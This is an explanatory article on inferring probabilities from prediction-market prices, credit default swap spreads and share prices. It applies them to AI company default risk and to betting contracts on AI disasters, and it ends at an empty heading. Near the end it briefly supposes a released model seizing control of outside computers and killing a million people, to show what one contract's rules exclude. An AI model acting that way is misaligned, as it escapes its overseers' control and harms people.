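# Using prediction markets and asset prices to forecast AI catastrophe and company failure

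## What does it take to read a probability off a price?

Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. The usual kind, an event contract, pays a fixed sum, most often $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange that opened in 2021, lists such contracts on inflation figures, central-bank decisions and many sporting events, and Polymarket is its main rival. Journalists and economists routinely quote the prices as probabilities. They read ordinary financial prices in a similar way, for example treating a high interest rate on a company's debt as a sign that the company may fail.

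Both habits are relevant to AI. Some economists and AI researchers think that AI could cause a disaster, or even human extinction, and others doubt that AI companies will earn back what they spend. Prices are appealing evidence here because the people who set them lose money when they are wrong. But prices track probabilities less closely than the daily quotations suggest.

### A contract at 20 cents

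The simplest reading of an event contract that pays $1 and trades at 20 cents is that the event has a 20% chance of happening. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to collect 30 cents on average from each contract, so they buy. A trader who thinks it is 10% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. The 20% is called an implied probability, meaning a probability calculated from a price under stated assumptions.

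*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) lists the conditions that must hold for the price of a $1 contract to equal the probability of the event: traders are indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs, trade competitively and pay no fees, and the market has enough money in it. Real markets violate all of these conditions to some degree.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2004) drops the assumption that traders share the same beliefs, but still assumes that they do not care about risk and that each has a fixed budget. Such traders put everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. A dollar buys five "yes" contracts at 20 cents but only one and a quarter "no" contracts at 80 cents, so the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts match only when a fifth of the money is on "yes". If budgets have nothing to do with beliefs, a fifth of the traders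 think the chance is above 20%, and nothing else can be inferred from the price. If four-fifths of them think the event impossible and the rest put its chance barely above 20%, the average belief is about 4%. If four-fifths put it just under 20% and the rest are certain of it, the average is about 36%. In general, a price P only confines the average belief to the range between P² and 2P − P².

The blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) replied to Manski that a price can be the best available predictor without equaling the average belief, and that he had not shown that any other way of pooling information predicts better. Manski did recommend surveys, but did not test them against prices. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) instead questioned his assumption about betting, since real traders seldom stake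 all they have on a small disagreement. If traders have logarithmic utility, so that each equal percentage gain in wealth matters equally to them, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − P) / (P(1 − P)) contracts at price P. The market price then equals the average belief, or the wealth-weighted average if wealth and belief are correlated. Under other attitudes to risk, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief, provided that beliefs span only about ten points.

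Wolfers and Zitzewitz also apply their model to a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which traded at 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 US election, while polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Across a range of assumptions about traders, the average belief consistent with both figures lies between 54% and 59%. That is close to the price, but they warn that the gap between price and average belief grows as prices approach $0 or $1, where a contract on a catastrophe would probably trade. Their model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet, which would not be true of a disaster.

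### What a dollar is worth when the event happens

To drop this last assumption one needs the basic equation of asset pricing:

price = E[M × Y]

Y is what the asset pays in each possible future, M is the stochastic discount factor, and E is the average over all futures, weighted by their probabilities. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, builds the equation from claims that pay $1 in a single state of the world, which are essentially event contracts. M is the price of such a claim divided by the probability of its state. For an investor who plans spending well, M measures how much an extra dollar would matter in that state compared with today, so it is higher in hard times than in good ones.

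Suppose that a slump has a 10% chance, that a contract pays $1 if it happens, and that a dollar in the slump is worth twice what it is worth in ordinary times. Suppose also that the interest rate is zero, so a certain dollar later costs a dollar now and M averages 1. Then M must be about 0.91 in ordinary times and 1.82 in the slump, since 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 1.82 = 1. The contract costs 0.1 × 1.82 × $1, or about 18 cents. That is nearly double the 10 cents that the probability alone would suggest, even though everyone knows the chance is 10% and nobody has made a mistake.

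The 18% is the risk-neutral probability, which would explain the price if investors did not care about risk. The 10% is the real-world probability, the chance investors actually assign. The gap between them reflects the risk premium, the extra return investors demand for bearing losses that arrive in bad times. The seller takes in 18 cents, pays out 10 on average, and keeps 8 as compensation for agreeing to pay in a slump. The buyer willingly loses money on average, as homeowners do on fire insurance.

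Run backwards, the same arithmetic shows how little the original 20 cents settles. If the event comes with a slump in which a dollar is worth double, the real-world probability is about 11%. If it comes with a boom in which a dollar is worth half, the probability is 33%. (With a positive interest rate, one first scales the price up by the interest due until the payout.)

Under a common assumption about risk aversion, a coefficient of two, a dollar doubles in value only when spending falls by about 29%, far more than in an ordinary recession. That makes the doubling in the slump example look too large, but share prices imply that M varies even more than it does in that example. Campbell shows that the usual reward for holding shares implies a standard deviation of at least 0.39 for M, compared with 0.27 in the example. Simple models of consumer spending can reproduce the 0.39 only with risk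 aversion of around 40. Because of this mismatch, known as the equity premium puzzle, nobody can simply look up the right M and divide it out of a price. A price contains belief and the value of money multiplied together, which Campbell calls a "util-prob", a word he borrows from the economist Paul Samuelson.

Some economists are content to use the risk-neutral probability, which combines how likely an event is with how badly people will need money if it happens. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Market-Based Probabilities*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that a household may pay a lot to insure against a flood it thinks highly unlikely. They argue that a government deciding whether to build a dam should use the risk-neutral probability because it takes that need into account. That seems right for the dam, but the figure doesn't measure how often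 the river floods.

Forecasters who don't correct for the risk premium can go wrong even on ordinary questions. D'Amico, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, told the financial news service MNI not to take raw market quotes on future interest rates at face value. Once she removed the risk premium, her estimates agreed with officials who had signalled that they would leave rates unchanged. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, give the same warning about Kalshi's prices, which they treat as risk-neutral probabilities. They add that contracts on extreme outcomes trade so rarely that the last price can be out of date.

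### Why a price might be worth trusting

The case for taking prices seriously rests on the efficient market hypothesis. Eugene Fama gave the standard definition in 1970, calling a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. As with the 20-cent contract, anyone who knows something that the price has missed can make money by trading on it, and the trade moves the price. Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945 that prices in this way pool knowledge scattered among many people, more than any central planner could gather.

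Pooling works well for some questions. In Angelini's data, the average forecast implied by Kalshi prices missed monthly headline inflation by about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for a forecast that repeats the previous figure. Diercks and colleagues found that on the day before each meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the outcome that Kalshi traders had priced as most likely was correct every time. These events recur and resolve within days or weeks, and the traders are still alive afterward to collect their winnings.

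Efficiency is hard to test for rarer events because of a problem Fama raised. To judge a price wrong, we have to assume what the right compensation for risk would have been, so any test of the market also tests a model of M. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) notes an exception for two assets with identical payoffs, which should have the same price under any model. In practice, their prices sometimes differ. Royal Dutch Shell shares traded at different prices in the United States and the Netherlands, and such gaps persist where something stops traders from closing them.

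So the hypothesis needs somebody who can profit by correcting the price, and who has the capital and the ability to wait. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) models prediction-market prices as discounted probabilities, because traders' stakes are locked up until resolution, the decision under the contract's written rules on whether the event happened. The discount is large for long contracts. Suppose a five-year contract covers an event that cannot happen, the exchange pays no interest on stakes, and safe bonds yield 4% a year. A "no" contract will certainly pay $1 in five years, so it is worth about 82 cents today. Unless "yes" costs more than 18 cents, a trader does better to buy the bonds than to buy "no". The price of "yes" could therefore stay at 18 cents for some time, even though the event is impossible.

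The person also needs somebody to trade with. According to a review of prediction markets in the magazine Asterisk (2026), a Kalshi contract on whether German Covid cases would pass 35,000 in late December 2021 traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then resolved "yes". One miss proves little, since things with a 3% chance do happen. But Kalshi's weekly Covid markets averaged $8,000, so an epidemiologist who knew better could win very little.

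### Default, disaster and the end of markets

A trader who corrects a wrong price must also survive to collect the payout, and money must still have value then. The AI-related events that people worry about fall into three kinds in this respect.

A company's default is the easiest case. Lenders lose part of their money, courts divide up what remains, and everyone else carries on trading. Investors already buy and sell insurance against default, and its price yields a risk-neutral probability by fairly simple arithmetic. That probability needs correcting for risk, more so if AI companies would tend to fail together in a general crash. It also covers only solvency, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of AI harm. An AI company can go bankrupt because a rival undercuts it or its investors lose patience, without its systems having harmed anyone. A company whose systems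 do cause harm may be rich enough to pay the damages, or the victims may be unable to prove in court who was responsible. If a company has a 10% chance of default and its systems have a 3% chance of causing a disaster, those figures are consistent with every disaster leading to bankruptcy and with none doing so.

A limited AI disaster is one that kills many people or destroys a great deal of property but leaves exchanges, insurers and governments working. An example would be a cyberattack by an AI system that shut down a country's power grid for weeks. A contract on such a disaster can pay out, and it would do so just when money is scarce, so the slump example applies fully and the raw price will tend to overstate the real-world probability. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) counts AI risk among the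 risks that investors can often hedge only in part, and concludes that a single risk-neutral measure is unrealistic. Campbell explains that where people cannot trade away all their risks, a dollar in the disaster is worth different amounts to different investors, and many versions of M fit the same prices. Two analysts could therefore derive different probabilities from the same price without either making an error.

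The remaining kind is a catastrophe that ends markets or humanity, and the equation can't be used to infer its probability from a price. If people survive but no exchange is left to settle the contract, Y is zero however much the holder needs the money. If nobody survives, M is zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, make the latter point, presuming that investors place no value on payments after human extinction. They add that M could also be zero in a world so rich that everyone already has all they could want. In all three cases, a contract that promises to pay only in that future is worth nothing today, however likely investors think that future is.

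## How is an AI company's chance of failure read from credit markets?

In the autumn of 2026 the price of insuring AI companies' debt against default rose to record levels. CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank were among the most expensive to insure. CoreWeave borrows to buy AI chips and rents out the computing power, Oracle is a database company that has become OpenAI's main supplier of computing, and SoftBank is a Japanese group that invests in AI. In mid-October The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* put CoreWeave's chance of default at 60%, based on these prices. Calculating that percentage takes two lines of arithmetic and an assumption about how much lenders would get back after a default.

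### From the spread to a probability

A credit default swap is a contract between two parties about the debt of a third. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of CoreWeave's bonds and wants to insure them against default for five years. It agrees to pay a bank a yearly fee in quarterly instalments. Traders call this fee the spread and state it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the insured amount. At a spread of 1,038 basis points, the fund pays $1,038,000 a year.

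If CoreWeave makes its debt payments for five years, the fund spends about $5.2 million on fees and gets nothing back. If CoreWeave defaults, the fees stop and the bank covers the loss, so the fund ends up with the full face value of its bonds, as *Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening* (2025) explains. The bank's payment depends on the recovery rate, the share of a debt that lenders get back after a default. With 40% recovery, the bank pays 60 cents for each dollar insured. A buyer doesn't have to own any bonds, so a swap can also be simply a bet on default.

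Now suppose that the bank does not care about risk and only wants to break even. Write s for the spread, R for the recovery rate and λ for the yearly default rate, meaning the rate at which a company that is still solvent defaults. Each year the bank collects s and expects to pay out λ × (1 − R). Setting the two equal gives

λ = s / (1 − R)

If the rate stays constant, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−λT), so

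chance of default within T years = 1 − exp(−λT)

CoreWeave's spread was about 1,038 basis points at midday on October 15, according to ABC Money (2026). Assuming 40% recovery, the default rate is 0.1038 / 0.6, or 17.3% a year, and the chance of default within five years is 1 − exp(−0.865), or about 58%. Oracle's spread of 288 basis points that week gives 4.8% a year and about 21% in five years. The data companies that publish implied probabilities use fuller models, which also discount the payments, but their results are similar. Bloomberg, using figures from ICE Data Services, reported an intraday peak of 1,194.5 basis points for CoreWeave and a default chance of more than 60%, while the calculation above gives 63% for that spread.

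The 40% recovery rate is a market convention for ordinary unsecured bonds, and the estimated chance of default depends on it. If lenders would recover only 20%, CoreWeave's figure at a fee of 1,038 basis points drops from 58% to about 48%. The estimate falls because the market fixes the fee, and if each default costs the bank more, the same fee covers fewer defaults.

The 40% recovery assumption may be too high for CoreWeave, because it has pledged many of its chips to particular lenders. In early December it borrowed $4.35 billion at three percentage points over the benchmark rate, secured by the chips that serve a contract with Meta (聯合新聞網, *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*, a Taiwanese report). Its unsecured bonds due in 2031 were yielding about 16% at the time. Thomas reports in *CoreWeave Eyes $4.5B Loan, but Bankruptcy Odds Rise to 21%* that executives plan to pay for most of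 the remaining expansion with loans backed by customer contracts. Each such loan gives its lender first claim on assets that the unsecured bondholders might have shared. If investors cut their expected recovery from 40% to 20%, the spread would rise from 1,038 to about 1,384 basis points even if the chance of default stayed the same.

### The widening of late 2026

These numbers were much smaller a year earlier. In November 2025 Oracle's five-year spread was 80 basis points, which Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) called the highest in about two years. On July 20, 2026 it reached 203 basis points, the highest since ICE's records begin in late 2008, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026). The credit rating agency S&P had just cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above "junk", because of its AI spending.

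On October 15, Westbrook reported for Reuters that S&P Global put Oracle's credit spread at 288 basis points, up 26 overnight, and SoftBank's at 424. Data from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) put CoreWeave's above 1,000. Spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also set records, though at far lower levels. On November 25, CoreWeave's spread had its largest rise ever, climbing by as much as 209 basis points to 1,534, according to ICE data cited in *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The article equates that spread with a default chance of over 70% in five years.

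After that, CoreWeave's spread fell by more than two percentage points in the week it sold the Meta-backed loan, for which investors had placed over $10 billion in orders, while Oracle's kept rising. Oracle's spread reached 384.87 on December 4, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target by nearly 20%, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*.

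The table shows the rule applied to the latest spreads. SoftBank's and Alphabet's come from *KI-Schulden* (2026), and CoreWeave's from *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, both pages on a German investors' site.

| Company | Latest five-year spread (basis points) | Default within five years, 40% recovery | Default within five years, 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,167 (about December 1) | 62% | 52% |
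| SoftBank | 501 (November 25) | 34% | 27% |
| Oracle | 385 (December 4) | 27% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 145 (November 20) | 11% | 9% |
| Alphabet | 94 (November 20) | 8% | 6% |

Bond prices offer a check on the swaps. Buying protection on a CoreWeave bond removes most of the default risk for its owner, so the bond's extra yield over US government debt should be close to the swap's spread. On December 1 the extra yield on the 2031 bond was about 1,128 basis points, against 1,167 for the swap, so the high price of protection was not limited to the swap market. Both prices could still overstate the chance of default, and there is a lot of evidence that such prices usually do.

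### How much to take off

The rule assumed a bank that doesn't care about risk, so its results are risk-neutral probabilities. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) cautions that wider spreads reflect investors' demand for more compensation and do not imply an imminent default.

In *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005), Hull, Predescu and White compared the default rates implied by bond prices in the late 1990s and early 2000s with Moody's records of actual defaults since 1970. For companies rated Baa, the lowest grade above junk, prices implied a default rate of 2.38% a year, about five times the actual rate of 0.47%. For companies with the risky B rating, prices implied 9.02%, about 1.2 times the actual 7.49%. Bond prices therefore overstated default proportionally much more for safe companies than for risky ones.

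Dividing by five, as for a typical Baa company, doesn't suit Oracle, even though its BBB- rating is S&P's version of Baa. Oracle's spread implies a default rate of 6.4% a year, far above what Hull and colleagues found for Baa companies and about a third of the way from the Ba grade to B. Companies with similar spreads had actually defaulted at around 4% a year, or roughly 19% over five years. If Oracle's rating is right, however, the historical record suggests only about a 2% chance of default within five years. The range from 2% to 19% depends mostly on whether one trusts the rating agency or the bond market. The same two calculations for CoreWeave, which S&P rates B+, give about 31% based on its rating and 54% based on its spread.

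These corrections are rough because the premium changes over time. Berndt, Douglas and colleagues (2005) studied default swaps in three industries and found that the premium fell by about half between the third quarter of 2002 and late 2003. An average ratio taken from calm years could therefore be badly wrong in a sell-off like the one in November 2026.

*Corporate Bond Default Risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2011) found a similar average over a longer period. Spreads on US corporate bonds from 1866 to 2008 were about twice as large as the losses from default. Spreads were poor at forecasting market-wide default rates, whereas share returns and volatility forecast them well. Defaults came in clusters, and in the railroad crisis of 1873–75 companies defaulted on 36% of the face value of all corporate bonds. Railroads, like data centers, cost a great deal to build before they earned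 anything, so an average over quiet decades may be a poor guide to an AI company in a bad year.

Some of the spread may have little to do with the company named in the contract. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) describes Oracle's swaps as the market's preferred way to hedge the AI boom or bet against it. Many data-center borrowers have no swaps of their own, so a bank that has lent to several of them can buy protection on Oracle instead, expecting Oracle's spread to rise if the sector gets into trouble. S&P Global describes a similar case, a large AI cloud company it calls "Company A". In February 2026 protection on that company cost 164 basis points, while spreads for similarly rated peers had averaged 68. Banks, insurers and corporate treasuries were all looking for hedges. If such buyers added 50 basis points to Oracle's spread in December,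 its implied five-year chance of default would be about 24% without them, instead of 27%. Nobody outside the dealers' trading desks can say how much they actually added.

Thin trading affects the estimated chance of default much less than the recovery rate and the risk premium do. *KI-Schulden* points out that a few deals can move the price of a single company's swap. There is no central exchange, so quotes also vary with the dealers each data company collects them from. But CoreWeave's quotes of 1,038 and 1,194.5 on about the same day only change the default chance from 58% to 63%. For Oracle on December 4, *Oracle Anleihen* reports 393.31 from ICE, while Markit, another data company, had 384.87. That difference changes the default chance by about half a percentage point.

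### Reading default from share prices

In 1974, Robert Merton proposed a method that doesn't need a swap. Shareholders own what is left of a company after it pays its debts. If the company's assets are worth less than the debt when it falls due, shareholders get nothing and lenders take the assets. A share therefore works like a call option, a right to buy the assets by paying off the debt, so the mathematics of option pricing applies to it.

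Let V be the value of the assets, σ their yearly volatility, D the debt due in T years and r the safe interest rate. Merton's risk-neutral chance of default is N(−d), where N is the cumulative normal distribution and

d = [ln(V / D) + (r − σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

The quantity d is the number of standard deviations between the company and default. Analysts can't observe V or σ directly, so they solve for both with two equations that use the total value of the shares and the share price's volatility.

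For example, a company might have shares worth $48 billion, with a yearly volatility of about 55%, and owe $70 billion in five years. If the risk-free rate is 4%, the two equations give assets of about $100 billion with a volatility of 30%, so d is 0.49 and the chance of default is 31%. If the assets' volatility were 20%, the chance of default would be 15%. If their value fell to $80 billion with volatility still at 30%, the chance would be 44%.

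The model also shows the effect of the risk premium. The 31% estimate is based on the assets growing at the safe rate. If investors expect them to grow by 8% a year, as compensation for their risk, the real-world chance of default is 21%. This correction requires knowing the expected growth of an AI company's assets, which investors disagree about.

In Merton's model, a company has a single debt and can fail only on the day it falls due. But CoreWeave has nearly $11 billion due in 2027 and much more after that, and a company can run out of cash while its assets are still worth more than its debts. Debt is also hard to count. S&P Global notes that Company A has large lease commitments, some lasting up to two decades, that are not yet on its balance sheet. Leaving them out of the model's debt figure, D, makes the company look safer than it is.

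If a company's shares are overpriced, Merton's formula overestimates the value of its assets and underestimates its chance of default. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds had already sold off by October 13, when yields reached 15%, and that its shares then lost 48% by the third week of November. Applying Merton's formula to the October share price would have given a lower chance of default than the bond yields implied. This is a single case that Protos picked out after the crash, so it doesn't show that bonds generally move before shares.

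In November, Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the day its board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, yet two days later the cost of insuring its debt reached a record high. In Merton's model, a share-price rise that large should reduce the risk of default unless volatility rises enough to offset it. Meanwhile, S&P put Nvidia's AA rating under review for a downgrade because of how the board had handled the affair.

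### Companies without swaps

OpenAI has no actively traded swaps and no daily share price. Its value is known only from occasional funding rounds, so an analyst using Merton's model has to estimate its volatility from that of listed companies. In the example above, using a volatility of 30% instead of 20% doubled the answer.

Prediction markets fill some of the gap. In late November, according to Protos, traders on Polymarket gave OpenAI and newly listed Anthropic each a 9% chance of declaring bankruptcy by 2027. CoreWeave has both a bankruptcy contract and a swap, so the two can be compared. Thomas compares Polymarket's 21% chance of bankruptcy by the end of 2027 with the swaps' figure of more than 70%, but the 70% covers five years. Over the 13 months to the end of 2027, the spreads quoted on the same day imply a default chance of between 21% and 25%.

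Polymarket and the swaps agree less about later dates. Polymarket's odds of bankruptcy by 2029 were only 28%, whereas the 60% chance of default over five years that Protos gives from swaps works out at about 43% by the end of that year. Part of the difference may be real, because a company can miss a payment without going bankrupt. But only about $435,000 had traded on the three CoreWeave contracts, so the later odds may also be stale or carelessly set. A 9% figure for OpenAI deserves at least as much caution.

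Oracle's spread is indirect evidence on OpenAI. About half of Oracle's future revenue depends on OpenAI, 财联社 reports, and the spread rose by 21 basis points on the news of the missed revenue target. If Oracle were certain to default whenever OpenAI failed, OpenAI's risk-neutral chance of failing within five years could not exceed Oracle's 27%. If Oracle would default in only half of those cases, because it could rent the data centers to someone else, the ceiling is about 55%. Neither ceiling helps much in judging whether 9% is right.

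### What kind of failure is in the price?

Financial news moved these spreads. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) linked Oracle's July record to cheap Chinese models, which might make computing capacity less profitable to rent out. The December record followed OpenAI's revenue miss. CoreWeave's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $23.6 billion and its cash flow from operations was $5.6 billion, so lenders and shareholders had to supply most of the difference.

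This dependence on outside funding also makes the debate about an AI bubble relevant to default. Economists define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash cannot justify. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review several ways of testing for one. The simplest subtracts the logarithm of a model's estimate of fair value from the logarithm of the market price and checks whether the difference keeps growing. Others need no estimate of value and search past prices for explosive growth, meaning growth faster than an ordinary random walk would produce. Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that bubble-like pricing was confined to parts of the sector, including private model developers and speculative data-center projects, while the largest listed suppliers had real revenue.

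None of these tests yields a probability of default. An overpriced company can stay solvent for years by selling its expensive shares, so a bubble may delay failure. The danger comes when the bubble ends and a company that planned to refinance its debts can't. Wang and Chen also accept that the problem Fama raised applies to their diagnosis, since a price may look too high only because the analyst's model of value is wrong.

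The consultancy Gartner made a bolder forecast in October, according to The Daily Upside. Gartner expects data-center operators to need $8.5 trillion through 2030, compared with $3.6 trillion of AI revenue, and over 80% of the smaller AI cloud companies to "cease independent operations". That would include companies bought by rivals, whose lenders may be repaid in full.

CoreWeave's defenders think the swap market has overreacted. Its chief executive called the October sell-off "irrational", ABC Money reports, and pointed to about $104 billion of signed contracts. Deutsche Bank told clients that customers with investment-grade ratings owed two-thirds of that sum. Nvidia has also agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing power that CoreWeave can't sell. These are good reasons to expect revenue but weaker reasons to expect it before the debts fall due, and about $22 billion of CoreWeave's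 contracts are with OpenAI.

Harm caused by AI could also lead to default. An accident could bring lawsuits, or a government could shut down the models that the company's data centers run. A spread reflects the risk of default from all causes, so it sets an upper limit on the risk from AI harm. At 40% recovery, the risk-neutral chance of an AI disaster that bankrupts Alphabet within five years can't be more than the 8% in the table, and most of that 8% presumably comes from more ordinary causes. This limit holds only if the seller of protection would be solvent when the claim comes in. If the same disaster would also ruin the banks that sell the swaps, buyers will pay less for the protection, and the spread will be too low to reflect the full risk.

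## How are betting contracts on AI harms written, and what do they say?

An event contract can cover one specific harm, whereas a spread on Alphabet's debt reflects every reason Alphabet might fail. By late 2026, people could bet on AI killing a hundred people, on the "AI bubble" bursting and on Anthropic halting its training. The price of each contract depends on how its written rules define the event, which can be very different from what the title suggests.

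### From a question to a price

Manifold, where people bet with play money called mana, lets any user write a question and its rules. Kalshi and Polymarket take real money and write their own questions and rules. Kalshi must also certify to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, that each new contract complies with the law.

Kalshi and Polymarket each run an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. Suppose one trader offers 20 cents for a "yes" contract and another offers 80 cents for a "no". The exchange holds the combined dollar, gives each trader a contract, and pays the dollar to whoever is right. Until then, either can sell their contract to someone else. The exchange has no stake in the outcome, but nobody can trade until someone takes the other side.

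The percentage that an exchange displays is often a price at which nobody can trade. Shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, so the displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between the prices for buying and selling "yes". The gap between those prices matters more for unlikely outcomes. Polymarket showed a 1.5% chance of a value below $1.25 trillion, but a trader would have paid 2.4 cents to buy "yes", four times the 0.6 cents they would have received for selling it.

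On an obscure question, the other side may never turn up. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution in the early 2000s, the logarithmic market scoring rule. It is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone, using a sponsor's money. If the program has sold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts so far, its cost function is

C(y, n) = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

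A trader pays whatever amount their purchase adds to C. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means that each purchase moves the price less. The price of the next small slice of "yes" is

P = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Suppose b is 100 and the program has sold nothing, so the price is 50 cents. A trader buys 50 "yes" contracts. C rises from 69.31 to 97.41, so she pays $28.09, or about 56 cents each, and the price moves to 62 cents. If the event happens, she collects $50, a profit of $21.91, and if it doesn't, she loses the $28.09.

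These amounts depend only on the prices before and after her trade. Moving the price from P₀ to P₁ earns b × ln(P₁/P₀) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₀)), a loss here, if it doesn't. A trader who doesn't care about risk therefore maximizes her expected profit by moving the price to her own estimate of the probability. If she thinks the chance is 62%, she expects to make about $3 by stopping at 50 contracts, but only about 23 cents if she buys 100.

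The sponsor in this example can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69. The maximum loss is higher for rare events. If the price starts at 3 cents, it is $351, but a trader who knows the true chance is 6% expects to earn only about $1.21 by correcting the price. Manifold also uses an automated market maker, with a different formula.

Someone must then decide what happened, which is easy when the contract sets a clear threshold and one body publishes the figure. According to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026), Kalshi uses data from S&P Dow Jones Indices to settle its contract on whether the S&P 500 share index will pass 8,000 in 2026. The contract's price fell from 72% on October 13 to 6% on November 20 as AI shares slid.

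To settle a contract on Polymarket, an approved person proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. Others can challenge the proposal, and if the challenges continue, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that the rules don't always specify whether preliminary figures count, so the proposer has to know how the source revises its data. A contract on a disaster's death toll would have this problem because early tolls are nearly always revised.

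Traders can dispute whether a contract should pay even when the event is well reported. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, many traders expected to collect on a contract about a US invasion. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'* reports that Polymarket refused to pay because the rules required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Nobody disputed the capture, but the traders had priced the contract on the word "invasion" rather than on the definition in its rules.

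### Who has to be at fault?

AI disasters are harder to define, because people will usually have played some part in them. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also covers incidents with 100 lost lives, excludes cases in which people use AI only as a tool, as they might use Photoshop. It also excludes a market crash that soon recovers, like the "flash crash" of 2010. The question's creator later clarified that a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI. If the AI's role falls somewhere in between, the creator will cancel the bets.

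Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series of questions with the same rules and different death tolls, starting at 100 deaths. The AI must have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Deaths don't count if the AI was correctly following the orders of someone authorised to give them, which would exclude deaths from an army's use of AI weapons in war.

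The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues AI risks, asks a broader question on Manifold, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* Deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars count towards the thousand as they add up over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. A country could therefore save lives by switching to self-driving cars and still cause the question to resolve "yes".

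On the forecasting site Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without staking money, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The table applies the four sets of rules to three imagined events. Some of the answers are judgement calls, as they would be for whoever had to settle the question.

| Event | $1 billion or 100 lives (Manifold) | 100 deaths before 2040 (Manifold) | Malfunction before 2032 (Metaculus) | 1,000 deaths blamed on AI by 2035 (Manifold) |
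|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal tells an AI agent to attack hospitals. It plans and carries out the attack, and 150 patients die. | Yes | Yes | No, it did as it was told | No, too few deaths |
| The criminal plans the same attack and uses AI only for research. | No | Probably no | No | No |
| Self-driving cars kill 1,000 people in many separate crashes by 2035. | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no | Yes |

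The forecasts are hard to compare because the questions have different deadlines and count different harms. In January 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 75%, from 135 forecasters, and the average was 64%. In April 2025 Manifold's price for at least 100 deaths before 2040 was 78%, but its question runs eight years longer. Spread evenly over time, the Metaculus median implies a yearly rate of about 20%, and Manifold's price implies about 10%. Part of the difference probably arises because the Metaculus question also counts $1 billion in damage, which a software failure could cause without killing anyone.

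The prices for higher death tolls mean very little. In early 2025, a similar Manifold series covering the years before 2029 put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56%, and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The first number cannot be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had bet on each question, and none of them had taken the risk-free profit this inconsistency offered.

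Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* had eight traders. Their prices implied a 22% chance of "never" and a 78% chance that it happens by 2100. They traded a total of 338 mana, about a third of what Manifold gives each new user for free.

That question also excludes much of what AI researchers worry about. The AI's actions must surprise its operators, and an incident doesn't count if the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Suppose a company's safety staff warn that a model may seize control of computers outside the company, managers release it anyway, and a million people die. The question could still resolve "no". So a low price would be weak evidence about the chance of a disaster that people had foreseen.

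### What would burst the bubble?

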